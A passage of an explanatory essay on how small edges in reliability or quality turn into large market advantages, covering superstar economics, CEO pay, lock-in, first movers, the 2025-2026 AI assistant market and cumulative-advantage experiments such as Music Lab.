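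Whether returns diminish depends on how much computing power it takes to halve the errors. If it takes twice as much, task length rises in proportion to computing power. If it takes ten times as much, returns diminish, because ten times the computing power only doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues show that shrinking gains in accuracy can hide steady growth in length, but their formula cannot show that this growth takes little computing power. METR's trend compares models by release date, so it doesn't settle the question either.

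Checking makes small differences in reliability compound less, because a mistake no longer has to ruin the task. Suppose a checker catches nine errors in ten and the worker redoes those steps. On a 100-step task, success rises from 13% to about 82% for a worker who gets 98% of steps right, and from 37% to about 90% for one who gets 99% right, so the better worker's advantage nearly disappears. But the better worker can still handle tasks twice as long, finishing about 690 steps half the time, compared with about 340 for the other. The advantage therefore remains if people respond to checking by attempting longer tasks.

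A worker who checks their own work may also miss the same errors twice. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals, one model family did better at first but filled its context window sooner. The other hardly improved, partly because it made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Software tests and mathematical proof checkers are more useful because they don't share the model's weaknesses.

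The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a worker averages 98% accuracy per step but is perfect on half of all tasks and 96% accurate on the rest. That worker finishes about 51% of 100-step tasks, compared with 13% for someone whose errors are spread evenly across tasks. When errors cluster like this, average accuracy is a poor guide to who can finish long tasks.

METR's results show this kind of clustering. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times.

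Many failures therefore come from something the model cannot do at all, and running it again or running a million copies would not fix them. In the running-total experiment, taking a majority vote among the same model's repeated answers helped only slightly. Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot replace quality holds for such tasks, and a rival with a somewhat better model could finish some of them on the first attempt.

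## Why do slightly better people and firms earn so much more?

A worker who makes half as many mistakes can finish jobs that a colleague can't. In many markets, far smaller differences in ability let some people earn several times as much as others who could do almost the same work. Economists usually explain this by the size of the market that one seller or manager can reach.

### Rosen's model of superstars

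The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the standard explanation, which has two parts, in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). First, buyers do not treat several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, partly because a dull concert takes up as much of an evening as a good one. Second, technology lets one seller serve many buyers with little extra effort. A singer puts the same work into a recording whether a thousand people hear it or ten million.

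Suppose listeners value a concert at $1 per point of quality and their evening at $20. They will pay up to $30 to hear a singer of quality 50 and $35 to hear one of quality 55. The second singer is 10% better but can charge 17% more, because the listener gives up an evening worth $20 either way.

The better singer also has a reason to serve more people, since each ticket brings in more. Suppose both singers expand until reaching one more listener costs as much as the ticket earns. If that cost doubles whenever the audience doubles, as it might for a singer who has to hire more and more expensive halls, the better singer serves 17% more people and takes in 36% more money. If recording and broadcasting reduce the rise to 15% per doubling, the same difference in talent leads the better singer to serve more than twice as many people and take in about two and a half times as much.

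Each extra point of quality adds more to a singer's earnings than the last, because it raises the price for every listener and better singers have more listeners. If reaching more people cost nothing, the best singer could serve the whole market, and other singers would find an audience only because tastes differ.

Adler (2005) notes in *Stardom and Talent* that economists disagree about how talent and success in the arts are related. Rosen thought that stars are more talented than their rivals, though the gap in talent is much smaller than the gap in success. In Adler's theory, stars can emerge among equally talented artists, because people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the work with others who know it.

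### Reward by rank

Frank and Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that large rewards for small differences had spread from sport and entertainment to law, finance, publishing and other fields. In *Falling Behind* (2007), his testimony to the US Congress, Robert Frank used tax software as an example of rewards that depend on rank. Once buyers agreed on which program was best, the lower-ranked ones soon disappeared, although the winner, TurboTax, may have been only slightly better than its nearest rivals.

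When prizes depend on rank rather than on Rosen's convex curve, a 10% improvement by every contestant leaves the order and the prizes unchanged. Everyone has still spent effort or money on improving, which is one reason Frank and Cook (2013), in *Winner-Take-All Markets*, consider much of the rivalry for top prizes costly and unproductive. Frank also points out that minor random events can easily decide close contests.

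Pay also depends on whether employers can compete for the best people. Televised games made star baseball players far more valuable to their teams in the 1950s, yet salaries grew little for decades because the "reserve clause" stopped teams from hiring one another's players. The pitcher Andy Messersmith successfully challenged the clause in 1975. Salaries then rose sharply, averaging almost $3 million a year by the time of Frank's testimony, even though the rule change had not made the best players any better compared with the rest.

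### A 0.016% difference between chief executives

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) estimates that the differences in talent behind large differences in executive pay can be very small. In its model, a better chief executive raises a firm's value by a given percentage, so the same talent adds more dollars at a larger firm. The largest firms therefore outbid the others and hire the best executives.

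Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier used pay and stock-market values to estimate how much executives differ in talent. In 2004, the 250th-largest American firm was worth about $25 billion, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million. They estimated that if the 250th-largest firm replaced its chief executive with the best one in the country for a year, at the same salary, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million.

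In the same model, the top executive earns 530% more than the 250th, a difference of about $44 million. Hiring the top executive instead of the 250th raises a firm's value by 0.016%. That is $80 million for a $500 billion firm, more than the extra pay, but only $4 million for a $25 billion firm.

Gabaix and Landier infer talent from pay rather than directly measuring what executives achieve. They assume that firms compete for executives and pay them what they are worth. They acknowledge that boards see only noisy signs of talent and that true ability must vary more than pay implies. But they also give a simpler argument that the difference is small. If a $25 billion firm won't pay an extra $25 million for a better chief executive, it must expect that person to add less than 0.1% to its value. This argument still assumes the board is trying to maximise the firm's value.

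The model can also explain the rise in pay over time without any change in talent. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American firms and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat checked later years in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*. Firm values fell by 17% and executive pay by 28% from 2007 to 2009, then values rose by 19% and pay by 22% from 2009 to 2011.

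The model fits other periods badly. Executive pay in the United States hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese executive pay did not keep up with the huge rise in firm values in the 1980s. Gabaix and Landier suggest that firms in both cases may have promoted from within instead of bidding for outsiders. Imitation could also raise pay. In their model, if a tenth of firms decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, the pay of all chief executives doubles. Some of the increase since 1980 may therefore have little to do with talent or firm size.

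### Superstar firms

A slightly more productive company can win a large share of its market in much the same way. If customers can compare prices more easily, more of them switch to the firm that offers the best value, so the same cost advantage brings in many more sales. Autor, Dorn and colleagues tested this idea in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), using US Economic Census data from 1982 to 2012. The data cover 676 industries in six sectors, which account for about 80% of American employment and output.

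Sales became more concentrated in all six sectors. Over the 30 years, the share of sales going to an industry's four largest firms rose by an average of about 14 percentage points in retail and 6 in manufacturing. These industries were still far from winner-take-all, as the top four firms' combined share averaged 22% in retail and 43% in manufacturing over the whole period.

Autor and colleagues studied why labour's share of income, the part of the value firms create that goes to workers, had fallen in many countries. In American manufacturing, payroll fell by 16 percentage points, from 41% of value added, but the average surviving firm's labour share fell by only about 3 points. The main cause was that business shifted to firms that spend relatively little of their income on wages. If one firm pays 70% of its value added to workers and another of the same size pays 40%, labour's combined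 share is 55%. If the second firm grows until it produces 80% of the total, the share drops to 46%, although neither firm has changed how it divides its income.

Labour's share also fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. By one calculation, rising concentration could account for about half the fall in the ratio of payroll to sales outside finance, but Autor and colleagues call such estimates "highly speculative".

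The leading firms did not generally extend their dominance to other industries. In 1982 the largest firm in an industry also operated in 13 others on average, but by 2012 it operated in fewer than 9 others. Amazon is an exception, having become powerful in several industries.

### Better firms or weaker competition?

Rising concentration might instead mean that large firms have become better at keeping competitors out. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, among others, blame weak antitrust enforcement in the United States. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger found that the average markup, the price a firm charges relative to its costs, had risen among listed American companies.

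Autor and colleagues also find rising markups, but attribute most of the rise to the growth of firms whose markups were already high. They question whether weak antitrust enforcement is the main explanation, because concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators were tougher on large firms, and because productivity and patents grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. Neither point rules out market power, since a firm can win its position by being better and later protect it by other means.

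Another explanation is intangible capital, such as software, data and designs. These cost a lot to create and little to reuse, which favours firms that can spread the cost over more sales. Walmart's systems for tracking stock and deliveries might never have paid for themselves at a small chain. Here the leader's advantage comes from size, so its managers need not be cleverer than their rivals.

National figures can also mislead about local competition. When a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only two, the chain's share of the country's sales rises while shoppers in the town gain a third choice. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that local concentration had fallen in much of the American economy as national concentration rose, but Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo found that in retail, local concentration had risen too.

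If sales moved to much more productive firms, productivity across the economy should have risen quickly, but its growth slowed from the mid-2000s. Autor and colleagues suggest that rivals may have become slower to copy the leaders. They also suggest that the leaders may be only modestly more productive, so a large shift in sales produced only a small gain in output. This second possibility resembles what Gabaix and Landier found for chief executives.

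### Do firms that use AI grow at others' expense?

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used employees' résumés to estimate how much American firms had invested in AI. Firms that invested more grew faster, largely by developing new products, and the growth was concentrated among already large firms. A Columbia Business School summary of an earlier version put the increase in sales at up to 14.6% and described a self-reinforcing cycle among larger companies.

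Such growth can raise concentration without harming anybody. If a firm with 10% of the market increases its sales by 15% while its rivals' sales stay the same, its share rises to about 11.3%. To show that it grew at its rivals' expense, researchers would need to find that they sold less than they otherwise would have. Well-run firms may also invest in AI sooner and, for other reasons, grow faster.

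The link between AI and market power seems to depend on whether a firm uses AI or develops it. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds no significant link between adopting older, non-generative AI and greater market power. For generative AI, it identifies opportunities for small firms but also advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities. By contrast, markups grew faster at firms with AI patents, particularly in information and communications technology, and sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was also more concentrated.

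The gains from using AI are still uneven. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), the share of these large American companies that had deeply integrated AI into their processes, or used it in what they produce, rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, with little effect on productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives and did find productivity gains. More than half of the firms had invested in AI, but many of the smaller ones were only starting. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more parts of the business performed better.

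The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that data on inventing AI, using it and buying it can lead to different conclusions. None of these findings shows that firms using AI have so far grown mainly by taking business from others.

### What a large prize can buy

A large reward for a small edge shows that the market is large, not that the winner can do much more than the runner-up. If the best chief executive in Gabaix and Landier's model retired, the second-best would run the company almost as well. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could win most of a market with a system only slightly more capable than the second-best. Its revenue would then be a poor measure of its lead in ability.

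Winners can spend their earnings on getting further ahead, and this is more worthwhile for larger firms. Suppose a research project costs $50 million and will cut a firm's costs by 1%. A firm with costs of $10 billion saves $100 million and should go ahead. A firm with costs of $1 billion saves only $10 million and should not, even if its researchers are just as good.

Firms can use their money to hire skilled people and buy promising competitors. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the leading firms are attracting a growing share of the AI specialists who change jobs. *Competition in the age of AI* describes an active, well-funded market in AI start-ups, which large established companies often buy. Such hiring and acquisitions could turn a lead in sales into a lead in ability. How much this helps a firm depends partly on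 the price. When several rich firms compete for the same engineers, they bid up salaries, and some of the gains go to the engineers, as they did to baseball players after 1975.

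## When does an early lead in a market become permanent?

A firm that wins a large prize still has to spend it well to get further ahead. But in some markets, a lead grows without such spending, because each new customer makes the product more attractive to the next. If the lead grows large enough, the market reaches lock-in, after which later choices no longer overturn the lead. How often the better product wins depends partly on how soon lock-in happens.

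### Arthur's model of two technologies

The standard model of lock-in comes from economist W. Brian Arthur's 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people choose it, for example because its makers improve it as they gain experience.

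Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer's natural preference is worth 2 units, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's value. At first, all buyers follow their own preference. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its lead is worth more than 2 units, so every later buyer chooses A, even those who naturally prefer B.

Until that happens, the lead follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with each new adopter as if by coin toss. The walk ends when either technology leads by about 20 adopters, which is certain to happen eventually. If popularity made a technology less valuable, buyers would favour whichever was behind, and the market would settle near an even split. This can happen with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the best dam sites run out.

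Arthur's buyers are evenly divided, so neither technology has an overall advantage. Suppose instead that 52.5% of buyers naturally prefer A. If the market locks in once either technology leads by N adopters, the general formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A a 1/(1 + (0.475/0.525)ᴺ) chance of winning.

| Value added by each earlier adopter | Lead that locks in the market | Chance that A wins | Average number of buyers before lock-in |
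|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 50 | 99% | 990 |
| 0.1 | about 20 | 88% | 305 |
| 0.4 | about 5 | 62% | 25 |
| 2 | about 1 | 52.5% | 1 |

Stronger feedback makes the more popular technology less likely to win. When feedback is weak, hundreds of people choose before the market locks in, so luck largely averages out. When it is strong, a short run of buyers who happen to prefer the less popular one can lock the market into it.

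A head start can outweigh the difference in popularity. With the barrier at 20, A's chance of winning falls from 88% to 64% if B already has 10 adopters when A appears, and to 40% if B has 15.

Even after lock-in, a sufficiently better rival can win adopters. When A is 60 adopters ahead, its popularity is worth 6 units, so a small subsidy for B would change nobody's choice. But if a new version of B were worth over 4 units more than the old one, people who naturally prefer B would choose it again, and if it were worth over 8 units more, everyone would.

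The feedback also has to continue long enough. In an earlier version of the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption level off. If popularity could never add more than 1.5 units in the example, nobody would give up a preference worth 2 units, and A would end up with about 52.5% of the market.

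### Where the feedback comes from

The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed network effects in the 1980s. Some are direct: a telephone is more useful when more people have one. Others work through related products. A video recorder is more useful if shops rent out more films for it, and shops stock more films for the kind of recorder that more people own. Buyers therefore try to guess which product will win, and if enough of them expect the same one to win, their purchases can make it do so.

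Two incompatible video recorder formats, VHS and Betamax, competed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. VHS gained its early lead because its developer, JVC, shared the format with several large manufacturers, and together they quickly built up production. Early VHS tapes could also hold a whole American football game, while Sony's Betamax tapes could not. The economic historian Douglas Puffert notes that film rental became important only after VHS was well ahead. Rental helps explain why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax instead of keeping a smaller share of the market.

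Network effects favour the leading firm only if its rivals' customers cannot join the same network. Someone with a telephone from a small manufacturer can still call everyone else, so the largest manufacturer gains little from its size.

Switching costs are what a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to retrain staff or the points saved in an airline's loyalty scheme. If a rival's product is worth $100 a year more but changing costs $250, a customer who expects to use it for three years should change, and one who expects to use it for two should not. Switching costs help a firm keep its existing customers but don't attract first-time buyers, so they are a weak defence in a market that is growing quickly.

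A product can also improve by learning from its users' data, which attracts more users, who supply more data. How much this helps depends on how good the product already is. If the error rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, a firm with twice its rival's data makes about 29% fewer errors. Customers will probably notice the difference between 10% and 7% errors, but they may not notice the difference between 0.1% and 0.07%. If they don't, the leader's extra data no longer attracts more users.

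### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of alleged lock-in to an inferior technology. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the typewriter's moving parts would jam less often. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY became the standard largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, never gained more than a small following. In his 1983 paper, Arthur repeated a report that Dvorak was 35% faster.

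Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the experiments showing a large advantage for Dvorak were unreliable. They cited studies that put the advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, and argued that retraining typists would never pay for itself. Puffert, who defends the idea of lock-in, accepts their point about retraining but quotes an estimate by ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

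A small improvement may not be worth the time it takes to retrain. Someone who types for two hours a day and becomes 5% faster saves a little under six minutes a day. If retraining takes 100 hours, recovering that time takes more than four years of working days.

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally that the owner of a better product can sell it below cost until it has enough users. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 units at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. B would be the better choice if more than 30 people had adopted each one, but buyers who consider only what each is worth when they buy all choose A. B's owner could win them over by paying the first 20 buyers a total of 63 units, and could then recover the money from roughly the next 20.

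This works only if the owner has the money and realises early enough that B will turn out better. Puffert thinks people usually lack that foresight when a technology is new. Nobody has shown, though, that settling on QWERTY was a large mistake. The layout has lasted for about 150 years against rivals that are probably only a few per cent better. Its success didn't make any one company dominant, because every typewriter maker could use it.

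### How often do first movers stay ahead?

Until the 1990s, most research suggested that the first firm to enter a market usually kept a large share of it. In PIMS, a widely used business database, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and almost half were market leaders. But the database left out failed firms. It also relied on firms to describe themselves, and 52% called themselves pioneers.

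To avoid both problems, Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, identified the first firms from books and articles, many of them written when the markets were new. In the 36 product categories they analysed, 47% of pioneers had failed and only 11% still led their markets. Pioneers' average market share was 10% with failed firms counted as zero, and 19% among the survivors. Leaving out failed firms therefore accounted for about half the gap between the 10% figure and earlier estimates. Golder and Tellis attributed the rest mainly to researchers mistaking later entrants for pioneers.

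The results depend partly on how one defines a market. Golder and Tellis, for example, treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, but Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying. On the other hand, Golder and Tellis deliberately included many categories with famous pioneers or long-standing leaders, which probably made pioneers look more successful than they usually are.

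Firms that led the market when sales first took off did much better than pioneers. They had entered an average of 13 years later, yet 53% of them were still leaders at the time of the study and only 8% had failed. Arthur's model would predict this if few people bought the product in its early years, because lock-in depends on how many more adopters a product has than its rivals. But these firms may also have stayed ahead because they were better run, and nearly half of them lost first place.

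Lieberman and Montgomery list four things that can protect a first mover: technology that rivals can't copy, scarce resources secured early, switching costs and network effects. Followers have advantages too, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and copy its products. In one study they cite, imitators could reproduce a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. In another, of 46 major innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

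Even network effects do not reliably protect the first firm. In a study of 45 office products and consumer durables that Lieberman and Montgomery describe, pioneers generally survived for less time where network effects were stronger. Network effects were more favourable to large pioneers and to pioneers of radically new products. Pioneers may fail sooner in markets with strong network effects because they have to guess what customers will want from a new kind of network, and a wrong guess is hard to correct.

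Arthur's web page *Increasing Returns* cites Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista as examples of markets where being ahead helps a company get further ahead. But Myspace, Yahoo and AltaVista had all led earlier. Their leads either had not yet reached lock-in or were too small to withstand a much better rival.

New generations of technology often give rivals such an opening. Digital Equipment Corporation successfully pioneered minicomputers but failed when personal computers replaced them. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a study of European mobile phone companies in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Samsung, by contrast, stayed ahead through several generations of memory chips by reinvesting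 the high profits it earned at the start of each.

### Do these conditions hold for AI assistants?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and soon had a very large lead. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in less than half the time Facebook took, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. By December 2025, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" to concentrate on the company's core products (Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025).

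In 2026, Hale reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that people were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini as well. The research firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% at the end of May, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude (IT之家, *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%*, 2026). ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million.

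The percentages are proportional to these user numbers, so Sensor Tower seems to divide each assistant's monthly users by the total for all assistants, including the smaller ones, which counts a person who uses two assistants twice. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall even if nobody stops using it. This is an important difference from Arthur's model, in which each buyer chooses one technology and keeps it.

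The change in revenue was larger. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's annual revenue rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. OpenAI's was then about $21 billion. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. In seven months, Anthropic's revenue rate had gone from less than half of OpenAI's to about one and a half times as much.

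Different accounting explains some of that gap. Mills (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The earlier figure of about $70 billion included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figures do. If the same adjustment applied in August, OpenAI's $40 billion would become about $56 billion, and Anthropic would still have been ahead, but by much less.

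OpenAI's early lead was not secure, partly because network effects, one possible source of lock-in, are fairly weak for AI assistants. An assistant doesn't answer someone's questions better because their friends use it too, although software developers may build more tools for the most popular one.

Most individuals can also switch easily, by typing the same question into another assistant. Switching is harder for businesses, which may have trained staff and built software around a particular model. Yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI mainly among businesses, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

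Rapid growth may explain why switching costs didn't protect OpenAI better. In You and Bye's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. More than two thirds of the $105 billion was new, so Anthropic could win much of it without persuading many customers to leave OpenAI.

User data do not seem to have been decisive either. ChatGPT had far more users than its rivals, so if more data always led to a better product, it should have moved further ahead. Perhaps the benefits of more data level off, or perhaps rivals with hundreds of millions of users already have enough. OpenAI's data may also have helped in ways these figures don't show, such as by slowing its loss of market share.

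Rapid improvement makes an early lead even less secure. Lieberman and Montgomery warn that rivals can easily overtake a pioneer when products improve quickly and customers largely agree on which are better. Both conditions hold in much of the market for AI models, at least for work such as coding. OpenAI's revenue rate hardly changed in October and November 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, attributes this partly to the poor reception of its new model. One early tester praised some of the model's features but did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

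The same conditions make Anthropic's position insecure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Forlini reports that Google's latest model was also gaining users. In Sensor Tower's data, three assistants accounted for 89% of the time people spent on assistant apps. A few large firms can therefore dominate the market together even if their ranking keeps changing.

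Scarce chips and electricity may protect the leading firms better than customers' habits do. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the shortage lasts, firms that reserve supplies early could leave too little for newcomers, although this would not protect the largest firms from one another.

Switching costs could also rise as assistants take on more personal work. Someone whose assistant remembers years of conversations and has access to their email, calendar and bank account would have to rebuild much of this with a new one. How hard it is to switch will depend on whether people can take their records and settings with them.

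## Do winners in self-reinforcing contests win by skill or by luck?

A product can take an early lead because it is better or because its first few customers happened to like it. Once later customers follow the earlier ones, the two cases look much the same from outside. The same difficulty arises in science. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown colleagues do for equally good work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have plenty receive more. One reason, according to *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists*, is that researchers tend to choose what to read by the author's reputation. This is an example of cumulative advantage, in which past success raises the chance of further success.

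### Pólya's urn

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn, which mathematicians have studied since the 1920s. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. After 100 draws, every number of red balls from 1 to 101 is equally likely. In about a fifth of urns, one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls, although neither had any advantage at the start. Chance has most of its effect in the first few draws. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the red share nearly always stays between 43% and 57%.

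Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, added a difference in skill. Two sides compete for units of wealth that arrive one at a time. If the more skilled side has X units and the other has Y, the more skilled side wins the next unit with probability

rX / (rX + Y)

where r is the ratio of their skills. With a 10% edge, r is 1.1. The more skilled side then has a 52.4% chance of winning the next unit when the two are level, but only about 35% when its rival has twice as much.

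Feedback eventually turns a small edge in skill into a much larger share of the wealth. Without feedback, the more skilled side wins 52.4% of the units and ends up with 52.4% of the wealth. With feedback, its share tends towards 100%, because its wealth always grows at a slightly higher percentage rate. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) shows that the same is true with many contestants.

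This takes a long time. With a 10% edge, the ratio of the more skilled side's wealth to its rival's doubles only when the rival's wealth grows about 1,000-fold. If the less skilled side happens to hold two thirds of the wealth after 1,000 rounds, the two will typically draw level after about 1.4 million rounds.

The table shows the chance that a contest is still open, meaning the two sides will be level again. Each side starts with one unit.

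| Rounds played | 10% edge, no feedback | 10% edge, with feedback | Equal skill, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 35% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 22% | 0.08% |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 12% | 0.003% |

Suppose one side has a 10% edge in skill. Without feedback, the chance that it has still not taken the lead for good has an exponential tail, and every extra 1,000 rounds cuts that chance by at least two thirds. Jiang and colleagues proved that with feedback the chance has a power-law tail, so its decline depends on how many times longer the contest lasts. If both sides start with one unit, a thousand times as many rounds will, in the long run, roughly halve the chance at most. In one of their simulated contests, the more skilled side took the lead for good only after 69,426 rounds.

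Contests between equals end sooner than contests between slightly unequal sides, because no stronger side is slowly catching up with a lucky leader. When one side is slightly more skilled, any lucky lead by the weaker side must eventually disappear, but it may last an extremely long time. Jiang and colleagues call this the "struggle of the fittest". More starting wealth makes the struggle much shorter. If both sides start with 10 units instead of one, waiting a thousand times longer cuts the chance that the contest is still open by a factor of at least 500.

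So far, the feedback has been proportional, so twice the wealth counts twice as much. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) varies this by raising each side's wealth to a power, β. Suppose the more skilled side has 10 units and its rival has 20, so it holds a third of the total. If β is 0.5, its chance of winning the next unit is 44%, well above its share, and it catches up fairly quickly. If β is 1, the chance is 35%, and it catches up slowly. If β is 2, the chance is 22%, and it tends to fall further behind. When β is above 1, the less skilled side can win for good, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

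Whether skill or luck decides a contest therefore depends largely on whether the advantage of being ahead grows faster or slower than the lead, and researchers can measure which is the case.

### Eight versions of one music market

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. Its success could mean that readers saw a quality the publishers had missed, or that the book got lucky. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, point out that settling the question would require releasing the book again and again in the same world and counting how often it succeeded.

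Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided at random among eight "worlds", and each person also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so the researchers could watch eight histories of the same market. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the most downloaded songs at the top.

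In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group whose members chose alone. A song's share also varied more from world to world than chance differences between independent listeners could explain. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A third run with 2,930 mostly older participants gave similar results.

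These findings complicate Rosen's account of superstars, in which a better performer reliably gets a larger audience. Success rose steeply with quality partly because people copied one another's choices, and this copying did not always favour the same songs.

But 700 or so visitors per world may have been too few to show how each market would settle. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) compared the earlier and later halves of each world's downloads with the songs' quality, and found that luck shaped the early rankings but most of its effect then faded. In the first run, the average correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about the level expected if everyone had chosen alone. In the second, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for people choosing alone, although the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds.

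*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested this more harshly by lying to people about which songs were popular. The experiment had 12,207 participants. After the songs had built up downloads, the researchers inverted the chart, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. Yet in van de Rijt's reanalysis, whenever the swap had put a worse song above a better one, the better song then gained ground. Among the later participants, the original favourite had already overtaken the song that replaced it at the top, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

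An inferior option stays ahead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 95% of people so far have chosen the worse of two songs, and 55% of the next group choose it. Only 15% of that group would have chosen it on their own, so its popularity has clearly influenced them. But its share is now falling, so the next group will feel less pressure to choose it, and so on until the better song leads. Van de Rijt found this pattern in six earlier studies. In a new experiment with enough participants to reach a stable result, the option that people preferred when choosing alone eventually won every trial.

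People usually responded less than proportionally to popularity, and in the urn model quality wins fairly quickly under that condition. Van de Rijt limits the claim to settings where popularity only provides information or pressure to conform. The claim does not cover products with network effects or shops that stop stocking unpopular products, where the feedback can be stronger.

### Success given at random

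Outside the laboratory, a researcher can give some people an early success at random and see how they do afterwards. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes a study in which van de Rijt and three co-authors did this on four websites: Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects; the review site Epinions; Wikipedia; and the petition site Change.org.

On Kickstarter, the researchers gave zero, one or four donations to projects that had none yet. Projects given four went on to attract about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but only 1.9 times as many as those given one. Proportional feedback would have made the second difference about fourfold, and the difference observed could have been due to chance. The donations had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal. On Epinions, giving four positive ratings instead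 of none raised later positive ratings by only 19%.

The first petition experiment, with 200 petitions, found no significant effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* and found that signatures attracted more signatures, but not many. A first success seems to matter most because it gets someone noticed, and further successes add little.

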